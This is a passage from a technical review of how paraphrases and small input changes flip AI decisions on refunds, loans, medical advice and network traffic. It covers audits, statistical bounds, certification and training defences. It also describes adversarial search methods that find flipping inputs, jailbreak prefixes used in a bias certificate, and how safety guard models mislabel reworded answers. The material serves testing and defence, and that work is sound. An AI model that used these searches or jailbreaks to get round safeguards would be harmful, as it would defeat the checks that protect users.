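Jev is one of the products tested, so any tie between Priest and Jev's maker, TypeSafe, would matter. The paper declares no competing interests and no funding. Priest isn't among the three TypeSafe founders listed on AI Engineer's conference page *Jev CEO* (2026). His UNSW biography, *Mr Colin Priest*, mentions no link to the company either, though a short biography might omit a minor one.

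### What the audit's controls show

When scoring identical texts a second time, Jev chose a different tier for 2.5% of them and GPT-4o-mini for 2.8%. One can't subtract these rates from the disagreement rates above, because they count any change among three tiers, while the disagreement rates count only changes between money and no money. Priest reports no re-run figure for GPT-5-mini, the least stable of the three systems.

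Jev's probabilities allow a closer comparison using total-variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of probabilities. A distance of 0 means the sets are identical, and 1 means they have no overlap. The distance averaged 0.021 for identical texts, 0.058 for the same text with the answer options reversed, and 0.091 for two paraphrases in the same style. Wording therefore had an effect beyond noise. Using paraphrases in different styles raised the average only from 0.091 to 0.092.

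Priest also divided the variation in Jev's probability of a monetary remedy among possible sources. About 47% depended on which model had rewritten the complaint, and another 39% depended mostly on the particular paraphrase. Option order and noise accounted for 12%, and style effects that appeared with both rewriting models accounted for only 1.6%. A tester using a different rewriting model might therefore have measured a noticeably different flip rate, so the sampler should be reported as part of the result.

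For the positive controls, Priest edited 200 complaints. GPT-4o-mini's rate of monetary remedies was 91.5 points higher when the customer documented a bank error than when the customer was at fault. For Jev, the difference was 72.5 to 78 points, depending on the cut-off rule. The ratios of 49 to 387 reported earlier compare the effect of facts with the largest average gap between groups. Opposite flips cancel in that average, so the ratios don't show that individual decisions are stable.

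### Did the rewrites keep the facts?

Two language models checked the rewrites of 40 complaints without access to the decisions. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged a material change of fact in 3.3% of rewrites and GPT-5.2 in 11.7%. Both had caught at least 98% of the deliberate changes in the positive controls, but they rarely flagged the same rewrites. They agreed on 84.5% of pairs, compared with about 82% expected by chance, since both leave most texts unflagged. Cohen's κ, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.16.

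To see whether altered facts explained the instability, Priest removed every rewrite that either auditor had flagged or in which a dollar amount differed. Disagreement between versions fell only from 5.0% to 4.7% for GPT-4o-mini and from 3.3% to 3.0% for Jev. Altered facts therefore don't seem to explain most of the instability, at least for GPT-4o-mini. The estimate for Jev is less precise and is consistent with a drop of up to 45%. Both auditors may also have missed some changes.

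### Rewriting every complaint in one style

If writing style causes the gaps between groups, a bank could have a model rewrite every complaint in plain, polite English before deciding it. Priest tried this on 500 complaints. GPT-4o-mini's education gap, measured in tiers, fell by 94%, and its social-status gap fell by 87%. The model's response to changed facts stayed almost the same.

The improvement was smaller in actual payments. The education gap fell from 0.63 to 0.14 points and the status gap from 0.80 to 0.42. Jev's age and education gaps reversed and ended up nearly as large as before. A bank that adopted this remedy would therefore have to audit it for each decision system.

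Standardising the text didn't make individual decisions clearly more stable. Priest suggests that a standardised text is just another paraphrase, so the decision still depends on its wording. Rewriting each complaint in three standard styles and taking a majority vote reduced disagreement from 4.1% to 3.6% for GPT-4o-mini and from 2.3% to 1.9% for Jev. This tripled the cost, and the reduction for GPT-4o-mini may be due to chance.

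### Medical advice

Medical decisions suit this kind of test because clinicians can provide answers to compare with. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) altered patients' messages in ways that should be clinically irrelevant. They swapped or removed the patient's gender, inserted typos and extra spaces, and made the language more uncertain or colourful. A language model, instructed to keep all clinical data, produced altered copies of thousands of notes. Four models, including GPT-4 and a smaller medical model, then made the three decisions used in the physician study described earlier.

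In the MIT News article *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments*, Zewe reports that advice to manage at home rose by 7 to 9% across the nine types of altered message. Colourful language had the largest effect. The models also made about 7% more errors for female patients, and were more likely to tell them to stay at home even after the researchers had removed all references to gender. Zewe doesn't specify whether these figures are percentage points or relative changes.

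The rise in self-care advice is a net change so, like the gaps between groups of complainants, it doesn't show how many individual recommendations changed. The direction of the change still matters, because telling a seriously ill patient to stay at home is usually worse than arranging an unnecessary visit.

*The MedPerturb Dataset*, by Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, presents a follow-up data set of 800 texts that adds clinicians' answers to questions about the altered texts. Fifty messages from cancer patients and 50 Reddit posts each appear in five versions (original, gender swapped, gender removed, uncertain and colourful). A hundred exam and dermatology cases each appear as a written summary and in two conversational forms. Each text has three questions, and clinicians and each of four language models answered every question three times, giving 7,200 human answers and 28,800 model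 answers.

The repeated answers show how much clinicians disagree with one another, and how much a model's answers vary, on an unchanged text, but fifty texts per group is a small sample. If a change flips the answer for five of them, the flip rate is 10%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 3% to 22%. Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues conclude that clinicians and models respond differently to changes in gender, style and format. The larger study described earlier, with ten physicians and newer models, gives more detailed results.

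### Results on newer systems

These tests rarely use the strongest general models of late 2026 to make the decisions. Priest used Claude Opus 5.5 to check facts and GPT-6 Sol to criticise drafts of the paper, but didn't measure the stability of either. It is still unknown how they would handle the same complaints.

More recent studies test typed decision models such as Jev. *SecJev* (2026) tested four sizes of a security model on 1,400 pairs of original and paraphrased questions, with the evidence unchanged. Accuracy fell by less than one percentage point at every size, and the answers agreed in 95.4 to 98.4% of pairs. On one task, though, a model with 9 billion parameters gave the same answer in only 77% of pairs, while its accuracy changed by one point. *Understanding Jev-Style System One Models* (2026) found a similar pattern for option order. Across eight orderings, the number of questions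 answered wrongly at least once grew by 27 to 29% for two versions of Jev, but accuracy hardly changed.

The wording of the question can matter more than the wording of the input. In *When Do Typed Decision Models Work in Transportation?* (2026), rephrasing the question raised Jev's agreement with travellers' recorded choices from 54.6% to 63.9%. Reordering the options moved agreement by up to 17.5 points with the least successful phrasing, compared with 2.2 points with the most successful. *Presentation Sensitivity in Typed Decision Models for Subjective Text Evaluation* (2026) reports that framing a choice as a rejection made Jev's answers inconsistent in 12.7 to 17.9% of cases on three tasks, even though the texts were unchanged. A bank can fix its question in advance so that customers don't encounter this variation, but a flip rate measured with one question may not hold after the bank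 rewrites it.

### From a sample to an upper bound

Suppose each variation drawn from the sampler has probability q of flipping the decision. In n independent draws, the probability of exactly k flips is

C(n,k) · qᵏ(1 − q)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

For k = 0 this is (1 − q)ⁿ, which shrinks as q grows. The upper bound u is the value of q at which seeing no flips would have a probability of only 5%:

(1 − u)ⁿ = 0.05, so u = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

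For n = 300, u is 0.99%, which is where the figure of about 1% given earlier comes from. A convenient approximation is 3/n. If the tester observes k flips, the bound is the value of u that satisfies

C(n,0)(1 − u)ⁿ + C(n,1)u(1 − u)ⁿ⁻¹ + … + C(n,k)uᵏ(1 − u)ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 0.05.

The left-hand side is the probability of seeing k flips or fewer when the true rate is u. Whatever the true rate, the bound is too low in at most 5% of tests. To see why, let q be the true rate and let k* be the largest number of flips for which the bound is below q. The bound is too low only if the test produces k* flips or fewer. The probability of that would be exactly 5% if the true rate equaled the bound for k*. Because q is higher than that bound, the probability is less than 5%.

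This is the one-sided Clopper–Pearson bound. Statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself instead of an approximation.

| Flips in 300 draws | Measured flip rate | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 1.0% |
| 1 | 0.3% | 1.6% |
| 3 | 1.0% | 2.6% |
| 5 | 1.7% | 3.5% |
| 10 | 3.3% | 5.6% |

A two-sided 95% interval allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end, so its upper limit is 1.2% when 300 draws produce no flips. Small samples give weak bounds. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026), which tests when a language model should decline to answer, reports upper bounds of 7% for no failures in 41 cases and 13% for none in 22. Even with no flips, a bound of 0.1% requires 2,995 draws, and 0.01% requires almost 30,000.

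The tester has to fix the number of draws in advance. A tester who keeps discarding samples that contain flips until one has none will eventually get a good bound for almost any system. Reporting several bounds also requires an adjustment. To be 95% confident in ten bounds at once, the tester can allow each a 0.5% chance of error, which raises the bound for no flips in 300 draws to about 1.8%.

### What the bound covers

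The bound applies to the sampler's output. If the sampler draws uniformly from the nearly ten million versions in the earlier ten-word example, a flip rate of 1% means that more than 97,000 versions change the decision. The sampler may also never produce some wordings that real customers use, and the bound doesn't cover those, however many draws the tester makes. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related limit for rare harmful outputs. If a sample contains none, the Clopper–Pearson lower bound is zero, so the tester can't tell from the sample whether any exist.

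A language model's error rate can exceed a chosen limit when the source of the inputs changes. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) uses Clopper–Pearson bounds to find confidence levels above which a model may answer unaided with an error rate of at most 20%. Only three combinations of model and data set received a certified level, and none did at a limit of 10%. When the researchers applied levels chosen on one data set to another, the error rate exceeded the 20% limit by as much as 30 points.

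Testers can easily mistake related samples for independent ones. Suppose a tester takes 10 complaints, draws 30 rewordings of each and sees no flips. The 1% bound for 300 independent texts doesn't apply to complaints in general, because rewordings of the same complaint aren't independent. If 5% of complaints flip under every rewording and the rest never flip, the true flip rate is 5%, but a random sample of 10 complaints has a 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 60% chance of including none that flip.

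With 300 draws, a tester can bound the flip rate across complaints by drawing 300 complaints and one rewording of each, or bound it for a single complaint by drawing 300 rewordings of that complaint. If the data already contain several rewordings per complaint, the sample size is the number of complaints, not the number of rewordings. With no flips among 10 complaints, the tester can be 95% confident only that at most 26% of complaints would show a flip under the same number of rewordings. Priest had 36,000 texts from each rewriting model but calculated confidence intervals by resampling whole complaints, which avoids treating rewordings of the same complaint as independent.

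### Certifying language models over distributions of prompts

Several published methods apply the same reasoning to language models. *Quantitative Certification of Bias in Large Language Models* (2024) estimates how likely a biased answer is when prompts come from a stated distribution. The paper explains that an attempt to prove that no prompt produces a biased answer would fail, because some prompt almost always does, and that conventional verifiers need the model's internal weights and don't scale to large language models.

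The tester first writes down this distribution and a rule for judging the responses, then draws prompts, counts failures and computes an interval. *Certifying Knowledge Comprehension in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Jain and Singh, 2024) introduced QuaCer-C, which does this for questions that require a model to combine facts from supplied information. *Certifying Reading Comprehension in Large Language Models* (2026), a later paper by the same researchers, generates the prompts from knowledge graphs, which store facts as links between named things. A path through the graph determines both a question and its answer, so a program can produce very many realistic prompts.

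LLMCert-B, from *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs* (Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues, 2025), is closer to testing decisions for discrimination. It takes sets of prompts that differ only in the demographic group they mention and adds a random prefix. The prefix may be a random string of tokens, a mixture of known jailbreaks (texts written to get round a model's safeguards) or a jailbreak altered slightly in the model's embedding space. The certificate bounds the probability that the set of responses is unbiased for the chosen kind of prefix. For a bank, sampling realistic styles would be more relevant than sampling random tokens.

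*Lumos* (2025) uses a language model to turn a specification in ordinary English into a Python program that draws the samples, runs the test and prints the Clopper–Pearson interval. A mistake in the program could invalidate the certificate, so someone should check that it draws samples independently and counts the intended failures. Failures are easier to count in decision systems than in chatbots, because a program can compare two refund decisions exactly, whereas judging bias in free text usually requires another model, which may be wrong.

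### Training for consistent decisions

A developer who finds a high flip rate can train the system to treat paraphrases alike. Pinneri and Louizos (2025), in *Guarding the Meaning*, did this with six guard models, which check whether a chatbot's answer is safe. In one of their examples, a guard model gave the polite refusal "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98, but gave another, "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations", only 0.41, below the pass mark of 0.5.

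Their method needs no human labels. A language model writes paraphrases of each answer, and the guard model scores them as p₁, …, pₙ. Training then pulls all the scores towards a common target p̂ by reducing the average distance

(|p₁ − p̂| + … + |pₙ − p̂|)/n.

The choice of target makes a large difference. Using the mean score often produced the fewest flips, partly because it made the models call almost everything safe, and accuracy on a labelled benchmark fell by about 1%. Pinneri and Louizos therefore choose the target from the shape of the scores. They use the 25th percentile if a few paraphrases look much safer than the rest, so that those few have little effect, the 75th if a few look much less safe, and the 40th if the scores are roughly symmetric.

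With this target, the average flip rate of the larger LLaMA Guard model fell from 44.5% to 24.7%, and its accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%. The other five models had flip rates between 27.9% and 50.9% before training and between 6.5% and 18.2% afterwards. These figures overstate how often answers flip in practice, because an answer counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes its label, and because the average gives equal weight to answers that the model first scored as clearly unsafe, ambiguous and clearly safe. Before training, the larger LLaMA Guard model's flip rates for these three groups were 50%, 83.3% and 0.25%. If most answers are clearly safe, the share that flip is far below 44.5%.

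The gains mostly carried over to styles absent from training, such as legal language and pirate talk, but the flip rate rose in four of 18 comparisons. For example, the larger Granite Guardian model's flip rate on answers it had scored as clearly safe rose from 18.9% to 26.9%.

A more serious weakness is the check on meaning, which was done by the same small language model that wrote the paraphrases. On a standard test of sentence similarity, only 64% of the pairs it accepted were similar enough. Requiring much higher confidence raised this to 92%, but the model then found only 6.5% of the valid pairs. One published example lists "Don't let anyone in" and "Prevent any unauthorized access" as equivalent, although the second would let authorised people in. Training on such pairs can teach a system to ignore differences that matter.

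Pinneri and Louizos also report that temperature scaling, which makes scores more or less extreme, reduced flips among ShieldGemma's ambiguous answers from 50% to 3%. But temperature scaling leaves every score on the same side of 0.5, so it can't change any labels, and the reduction must come from moving answers between the three groups. The decisions were no more stable, as with the smoother scores in the complaint audit.

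### Correcting for random changes to a prompt

Zhou, Aleshina and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Non-Adversarial Robustness in Large Language Models*, propose a cheaper correction for typos, invisible characters and changes of layout. Such edits don't just scatter a model's scores at random. They can also push the average score in one direction. If M(x) is the score for a prompt x and δ is a random edit, the average shift is

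E[M(x + δ)] − M(x).

The method estimates this shift from examples and subtracts it from the model's output. In the more flexible version, the correction is a linear function of the model's internal representation of the prompt. This requires one extra calculation but no retraining of the whole model.

Zhou and colleagues tested three open-weight models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, on tasks where random edits had reduced accuracy. For layout changes, the correction recovered on average 93% of the lost accuracy for Qwen, 68% for Olmo and 20% for Llama, though Llama's results varied widely between tasks. For typos and similar edits, it recovered 51 to 66%. The correction also reduced accuracy on unedited prompts in every case. The drop was 1 to 5% for most combinations of model and edit type, but the correction for typos caused drops of 13% for Olmo and 16% for Llama. It could therefore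 reduce overall accuracy for a bank whose customers mostly send clean text.

The same analysis can certify individual prompts. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random quantity with variance V differs from its mean by more than t with a probability of at most V/t². To keep that probability below 10%, t must be about 3.2 standard deviations. The method certifies a prompt if its score is farther from the decision boundary than the average shift plus this margin. At most 10% of random edits can then change a correct answer. The correction raised the share of certified prompts from 9% to 56% for Qwen under layout changes, but only from 9% to 14% for Olmo under typos. The certificates cover only edits from the assumed distribution. The correction also requires access to the model's weights, which a bank using a hosted model usually doesn't have.

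## Searching for a variation that changes the decision

Suppose 100 of the nearly ten million versions in the earlier ten-word example would make the bank's system deny a refund. A random sample of 300 versions has about a 0.3% chance of including any of them, and a tester would need roughly 290,000 draws for a 95% chance. A directed search usually needs far fewer tries, because it uses the system's score for each version to choose what to try next.

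### What a search can show

One valid variation that gets the wrong response proves that the system isn't robust at that input, however the tester found it. If a search finds no such variation, the system may still not be robust there, because the search may have missed one. Researchers often report robust accuracy, the share of inputs that the system still gets right after a search, which is therefore only an upper limit on worst-case robustness.

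A search also does not measure how often failures occur. It may find a wording that no customer would use, so the tester still needs a flip rate from random samples to estimate how many customers are affected.

If a system can answer the same request differently from one run to the next, the tester should run the original and the altered text several times each before reporting a failure. If 1% of the system's decisions change at random, a search that tries 500 texts will produce about five changed decisions even if the wording has no effect.

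If the variation set is small, a program can test every variation instead of searching. The synonym lists for the example complaint allow 48 texts, and the loan row has eight valid versions. If the system always gives the same answer to the same input, testing them all establishes whether any variation in the set changes the decision for that complaint or row.

### Replacing one word at a time

For larger sets, the simplest directed search is greedy word replacement. It needs a score, such as the probability of a refund, and works as follows.

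1. Delete each replaceable word in turn, record how far the score falls, and rank the words by the size of the fall.
2. Try every permitted substitute for the highest-ranked word and keep the one that lowers the score most. If none lowers it, keep the original word.
3. Do the same for the next word, leaving the earlier changes in place.
4. Stop when the decision flips, when the number of changed words reaches the budget, or when no words remain.

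Suppose an invented system gives the example complaint a refund score of 0.62 and pays if the score is at least 0.5.

| Word | Score when deleted | Substitutes tried | Score after this step |
|---|---|---|---|
| refund | 0.41 | reimbursement | 0.56 |
| charged | 0.52 | billed | 0.53 |
| request | 0.57 | want (0.51), seek (0.54) | 0.51 |
| fee | 0.59 | charge | 0.49 |
| although | 0.61 | None, because the decision has flipped | |

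The search found "On 3 March you billed me a $35 overdraft charge although my account was in credit. I want a reimbursement." It ran the system 11 times, compared with 48 for the whole set. Deleting "refund" also took the score below 0.5, but this doesn't count as a failure because the specification doesn't permit deletions, which the search uses only to rank the words. With a budget of three changed words, the search would have stopped at 0.51 and found nothing.

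TextFooler made this procedure a standard test for text classifiers in 2019, although most of its successes disappeared under the stricter limits on meaning described earlier. But the procedure works with any list of substitutes, including one a bank has checked by hand.

Score-guided search also suits typed decision models such as Jev, whose probabilities can serve as the score. If a system returns only "refund" or "no refund", the search has no score to rank rewordings by. The tester can instead start from a heavily reworded version that flips the decision and restore the original words one at a time, keeping each restoration that leaves the decision flipped. This produces a failure with fewer changes, which is easier to check and explain.

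### Keeping several candidates

Greedy replacement can miss failures that depend on a combination of words. Suppose "though" and "seek" each raise the refund score slightly when used alone, but together lower it below 0.5. The search rejects each word on its own, so it never tests the pair.

Beam search reduces this problem by keeping several candidates. In each round, it makes every permitted one-word change to each candidate, scores the results and keeps the b lowest-scoring texts. If ten words have four replacements each and b is 5, three rounds take at most 40 + 5 × 36 + 5 × 32 = 380 runs. There are 8,440 texts with one to three changed words, so beam search still leaves most of them untested.

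Evolutionary search keeps a larger population of altered texts and combines them. The program picks two texts with low scores and builds a new one by taking each word from one parent or the other. If one parent contains "billed" and "reimbursement" and the other contains "want", the new text may contain all three. The program also occasionally makes random replacements, which can add words that neither parent has. It then scores the new texts, discards the worst and repeats. GeneticAttack, the other program in the study by Morris and colleagues, works this way.

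With synonym lists, any such combination stays within the variation set unless it exceeds the budget, in which case the program has to undo some changes. Whole-sentence paraphrases don't line up word by word, so a tester would have to use a language model to generate new rewordings of the lowest-scoring texts and check the meaning of each result.

### Why image gradients don't produce words

For images, a search can compute the gradient, which shows how the score responds to a small change in each pixel, and adjust all the pixels at once. It can also compute a gradient g for a word's embedding, but following it rarely leads to a suitable substitute because of the embedding gap. The word nearest to the new point is normally still the original after a small step, and may have an unrelated meaning after a large one.

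The gradient can still help to choose substitutes. If e(w) is the embedding of w, replacing w with w′ changes the score by roughly

(e(w′) − e(w)) · g.

Suppose g for "request" is (0.2, −0.1) in a model with two-dimensional embeddings. If "want" differs from "request" by (−0.3, 0.4) and "seek" differs by (0.1, 0.5), the predicted changes are −0.10 for "want" and −0.03 for "seek", so the search should try "want" first. The prediction is reliable only for tiny steps, and words are often far apart, so the program has to run the system on the substitute to find its actual effect. The program also needs access to the model's weights.

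### Gradient steps that respect a table's rules

Gradient search works better on numeric columns because small changes to a number often produce another valid value. It is harder to keep integers whole, categories valid and domain constraints satisfied. Constrained Adaptive Attack (CAA) combines a gradient search called CAPGD with an evolutionary search called MOEVA.

CAPGD tries to increase

L(x) = error(x) − Σᵢ penalty(x, ωᵢ),

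where the error measures how badly the model classifies the row and each penalty is the one described earlier for the rule ωᵢ. As Simonetto and colleagues describe it, each step has four parts.

1. Move the row in the direction that increases L fastest.
2. If the row is now too far from the original, bring it back to the permitted distance.
3. Combine this move with the previous one, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, so that the search keeps some momentum.
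4. Repair the columns that a rule defines exactly, by recomputing them from the others.

In the earlier loan example, a step that raises the amount borrowed would leave the instalment too low, and the repair corrects the instalment. Rules such as "open accounts can't exceed total accounts" don't define a single value, so CAPGD uses the penalty to enforce them.

The step length starts at twice the permitted distance. At set checkpoints, the program halves it if fewer than three quarters of the recent steps increased L, or if the best value hasn't improved since the last checkpoint. The search runs twice, once from the original row and once from a random row nearby, in case the original lies in an area where every step leads to invalid rows.

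If CAPGD fails, the search continues with MOEVA, which evolves a population of altered rows towards a low probability for the correct class, a small distance from the original and few broken rules. It needs only the model's output probabilities, so it also works on models without gradients. With the usual settings, it creates 100 new rows in each of 100 generations, so it runs the model 10,000 times for every original row.

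Simonetto and colleagues tested the combination on five kinds of neural network for tabular data. They attacked only rows from the class that matters most in each data set, such as bad loans or botnet traffic. An altered row that broke a rule counted as a failed attack. The table gives the share of these rows that the model classified correctly before and after each search.

| Data and model | Before | After CAPGD | After MOEVA | After CAA |
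|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loans, TabTransformer | 69.5% | 27.1% | 10.7% | 7.9% |
| Loans, VIME | 67.0% | 2.6% | 24.1% | 2.4% |
| Loans, STG | 66.4% | 55.5% | 55.4% | 53.6% |
| Botnets, VIME | 95.1% | 95.1% | 40.8% | 40.8% |
| Botnets, TabNet | 96.1% | 96.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

A tester who used only the gradient search would have concluded that the botnet detectors were robust. On most of the other data, running the fast gradient search first saves time because it leaves MOEVA fewer rows to process. For one loan model, CAA took a fifth as long as MOEVA alone.

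These results use a looser standard of validity than semantic robustness requires. CAA checks that an altered row follows the table's rules, but it assumes that the right answer is unchanged. The permitted distance of 0.5 lets a single column change by half its range, and an applicant who asks for a much smaller loan may well deserve approval. Some of the flips in the loan data may therefore be correct decisions.

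A tester can avoid this by building the expected response into the rules. To test for movement in one direction, the tester starts the search from an approved application and allows it only to raise the income or lower the debt, so any refusal it finds is a failure.

### How much a search can miss

In experiments with an earlier version of the attack, from 2023, Simonetto and colleagues varied how many times MOEVA could run the model on each row. RLN, in the table below, is another neural network for tabular data.

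| Runs per row | Botnets, RLN | Botnets, TabTransformer | Loans, RLN |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 96.4% | 95.3% | 1.7% |
| 10,000 | 94.0% | 95.3% | 0.6% |
| 20,000 (100 generations of 200 rows) | 30.3% | 95.3% | 4.2% |
| 40,000 | 1.0% | 95.3% | 7.6% |

With the usual 10,000 runs, the RLN botnet detector looked almost as robust as TabTransformer. With four times as many, the search found an RLN failure for nearly every row, while TabTransformer's result didn't change. The 2024 experiments also found no drop for TabTransformer, even with 1,000 generations. TabTransformer may be robust on these rows, but only a proof could establish that.

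A larger budget doesn't always help. In the loan column, the search found slightly fewer failures with 40,000 runs than with 10,000, so a tester should try several settings and count a row as a failure if any of them succeeds. Different methods also find different failures. On the STG loan model, a best-first search that Kireev and colleagues had used brought robust accuracy down to 53.0%, slightly below CAA's 53.6%.

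### TabularBench and the cost of ignoring constraints

TabularBench uses CAA to compare more than 200 models on five data sets: loans, phishing addresses, botnet traffic, malware and the survival of intensive-care patients. It covers the same five kinds of network, each with ordinary training and with adversarial training, which adds rows altered by an attack to the training data. Some models also train on extra synthetic rows.

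Ordinary accuracy predicted robustness poorly. After ordinary training, the five loan models classified between 66.4% and 69.5% of bad loans correctly, but their robust accuracy ranged from zero to 53.6%. The malware detectors withstood nearly every attack without special training.

Simonetto and colleagues also ran the attack without giving it the rules that relate the columns. It then produced many invalid rows, which counted as failed attacks. These are the results for the phishing detectors after ordinary training.

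| Model | No attack | Attack ignores the rules | Attack obeys the rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.4% | 90.1% | 10.8% |
| TabTransformer | 93.6% | 82.5% | 8.9% |
| STG | 93.3% | 59.6% | 58.0% |
| VIME | 92.5% | 53.3% | 49.5% |
| TabNet | 93.4% | 29.9% | 11.0% |

The attack that ignored the rules made RLN and TabTransformer look the most robust, although they were the two weakest. On the loan data, it found essentially no valid failures for any model. Ignoring the rules overstates robustness here because the benchmark doesn't count invalid rows as successful attacks. A test that did count them would make the models look less robust than they are.

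### Which training defences helped

Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's robust accuracy on loans from 7.9% to 70.3% and RLN's from zero to 63.0%. On phishing, it raised STG's from 58.0% to 90.0%. The 2023 experiments suggest that training doesn't require valid rows. Simonetto and colleagues trained on altered rows generated without enforcing the constraints, which take less computation to generate, and the models still became more robust to attacks that satisfied the constraints.

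VIME's robust accuracy on loans rose much less, from 2.4% to 10.4%. Adding synthetic rows from TVAE, a generative model for tables, to the adversarial training raised it to 66.1%, while overall accuracy fell only from 65.1% to 62.8%. No source of extra rows was best for every model and data set. The simplest, Cutmix, which makes a new row by mixing half the columns of two rows from the same class, gave the best result in 7 of the 20 combinations. In 4 others, adversarial training worked best without extra rows.

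Some of the highest scores are misleading because the benchmark attacks only one class. After adversarial training, the TabNet phishing detector kept 91.8% of its correct answers on phishing addresses under attack, but its overall accuracy was only 70.0%. Its published precision and recall imply that it also flagged about 59% of legitimate addresses. One TabNet loan model scored 100% because it rejected every applicant. Simonetto and colleagues left models like this one out of their main comparisons, but interpreting the scores in the full results requires checking accuracy on both classes.

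### Attacks on tabular foundation models

TabPFN and TabICL are tabular foundation models, trained in advance on large numbers of synthetic tables. The bank gives the model a set of labelled rows, called the context, along with each new application, and the model predicts the application's class without changing its weights. The usual alternative is XGBoost, which trains a long series of small decision trees on the bank's own data.

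In *On the Robustness of Tabular Foundation Models*, Djilani, Simonetto and colleagues (2025) ran CAA against both kinds of model while enforcing the domain constraints. Each entry gives the accuracy on the attacked class before and after the search.

| Model | Loans | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFN v2 | 59.7% → 9.0% | 97.1% → 25.2% | 70.7% → 30.8% |
| TabICL | 59.6% → 10.2% | 96.7% → 20.2% | 75.5% → 30.5% |
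| XGBoost | 67.9% → 10.3% | 97.4% → 16.3% | 80.4% → 35.7% |
| STG | 66.0% → 52.6% | 93.3% → 56.9% | 77.6% → 63.6% |
| TabPFN v2, hardened context | 60.4% → 41.2% | 96.2% → 69.4% | 70.7% → 51.5% |
| TabICL, hardened context | 60.3% → 39.6% | 97.3% → 75.6% | 76.2% → 54.7% |

The foundation models were about as vulnerable as XGBoost, doing slightly better on phishing and slightly worse on intensive care. STG was far more robust than all three. The comparison with XGBoost isn't quite fair, because decision trees have no useful gradients, so only the evolutionary half of CAA applies to them.

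Djilani and colleagues also tested altered rows made for one model on other models. On loan data, rows made for VIME reduced TabICL's accuracy to 8.8%, lower than the 10.2% that CAA reached by attacking TabICL directly. So a tester without access to a system's weights can search on a substitute model and then run the results on the real system. The method is less dependable on other data, such as phishing, where the same procedure left TabICL with 69.1% accuracy.

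The hardened contexts in the table come from a defence called adversarial in-context learning, which leaves the model's weights unchanged. The program divides the context into five parts, alters the rows in one part to make the model misclassify them, and puts them back with their correct labels. It repeats this for each part over as many as 20 rounds, always starting from the clean rows so that the changes don't build up. With rows from CAA, the defence worked better than fine-tuning the weights, which raised TabPFN's robust accuracy on loans to only 12.0%. The defence changed overall accuracy by at most about two points.

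These gains may not hold against a different search, because Djilani and colleagues used CAA both to build the contexts and to test them. When they built TabPFN's phishing context using only CAPGD, which needs less compute, the model kept 94.7% accuracy against CAPGD but only 25.9% against CAA, barely more than without a defence. Even with contexts built using CAA, neither foundation model matched the 69.9% accuracy that the adversarially trained TabTransformer kept on loans.

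### Comparing a search with random noise

A search may have a high success rate only because the model is so sensitive that almost any change of the same size would flip its decisions. Nassiri, Challa and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* by comparing a gradient search with random noise.

The study tested three models, TabPFN-2.5, TabICL and XGBoost, on two sets of network traffic records, CIC-IDS2017 and N-BaIoT. For each model, a small neural network learned to imitate its output probabilities. The search used 50 gradient steps on this imitation to alter rows, which were then tested on the real model. The budget ε was the most that any column could change, in standard deviations. The control changed every column by a random amount between −ε and ε. The study then subtracted the share of decisions that this noise flipped from the share that the search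 flipped.

| Data and model | Largest gap over noise | Gap at ε = 0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS2017, TabPFN-2.5 | 0.380 at ε = 0.20 | |
| CIC-IDS2017, XGBoost | 0.385 at ε = 0.30 | |
| CIC-IDS2017, TabICL | at least 0.351 (its value at ε = 0.05) | 0.006 |
| N-BaIoT, TabPFN-2.5 | 0.543 at ε = 0.30 | |
| N-BaIoT, XGBoost | 0.520 at ε = 0.10 | 0.386 |
| N-BaIoT, TabICL | 0.514 at ε = 0.50 | 0.514 |

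On CIC-IDS2017, the search had almost the same advantage over noise against TabPFN-2.5 as against XGBoost. At the larger budgets, noise flipped TabICL's decisions nearly as often as the search did. This is concerning because it means TabICL can fail without anyone looking for a weakness. On N-BaIoT, TabICL showed the reverse pattern, with almost no gap between search and noise at the smallest budget and a large one at the highest.

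This control somewhat favors the search, because random amounts between −ε and ε average only half the permitted change, while a gradient search can move every column the full distance. Noise that moved each column by exactly ε in a random direction would be a stricter control. For a method like MOEVA, which runs the model 10,000 times per row, the fair control would be 10,000 random valid rows. Djilani and colleagues compared CAA only with unchanged data, so their results don't show how much of the damage random changes would have caused.

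In the study by Nassiri and colleagues, the search and the noise could also change every column, 75 in one data set and 114 in the other. Values didn't have to be whole numbers or follow any rules relating the columns, so an altered record might contain a fractional number of packets. The paper therefore presents its results as theoretical weaknesses of the models and doesn't claim that an attacker could produce the corresponding traffic.

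## Proving that no variation in a region changes a text classifier's output

A search can miss failures, so a proof has to cover every variation in the set. Image verifiers do this by enclosing the variations in a region of vectors, calculating bounds on the network's output that hold throughout the region, and checking that the predicted class still scores highest in the worst case. GenProve did this for a path between two faces. For text, the region has to enclose the embeddings of words or sentences.

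If the check fails, the system may still be robust, because the calculated limits may be too wide or the region may contain vectors that don't correspond to any text.

### Interval bounds

The simplest region is a box, which gives each coordinate a lower limit l and an upper limit u. For a word with permitted substitutes, l and u are the smallest and largest values of that coordinate among the embeddings of the word and its substitutes. Interval bound propagation then uses these limits to compute limits on the outputs of each network layer in turn.

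A linear layer computes y = Wx + b. Let W⁺ contain the positive weights and W⁻ the negative ones, with zeros elsewhere. Then

W⁺l + W⁻u + b ≤ y ≤ W⁺u + W⁻l + b.

The lower limit combines each positive weight with the smallest possible input and each negative weight with the largest. A ReLU never decreases when its input increases, so its limits are

max(0, l) ≤ ReLU(x) ≤ max(0, u).

After the last layer, the verifier compares the lower bound on the correct class's score with the upper bounds on the other classes' scores. If the lower bound is higher than all of them, the classifier makes the same decision everywhere in the box.

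### An example with two replaceable words

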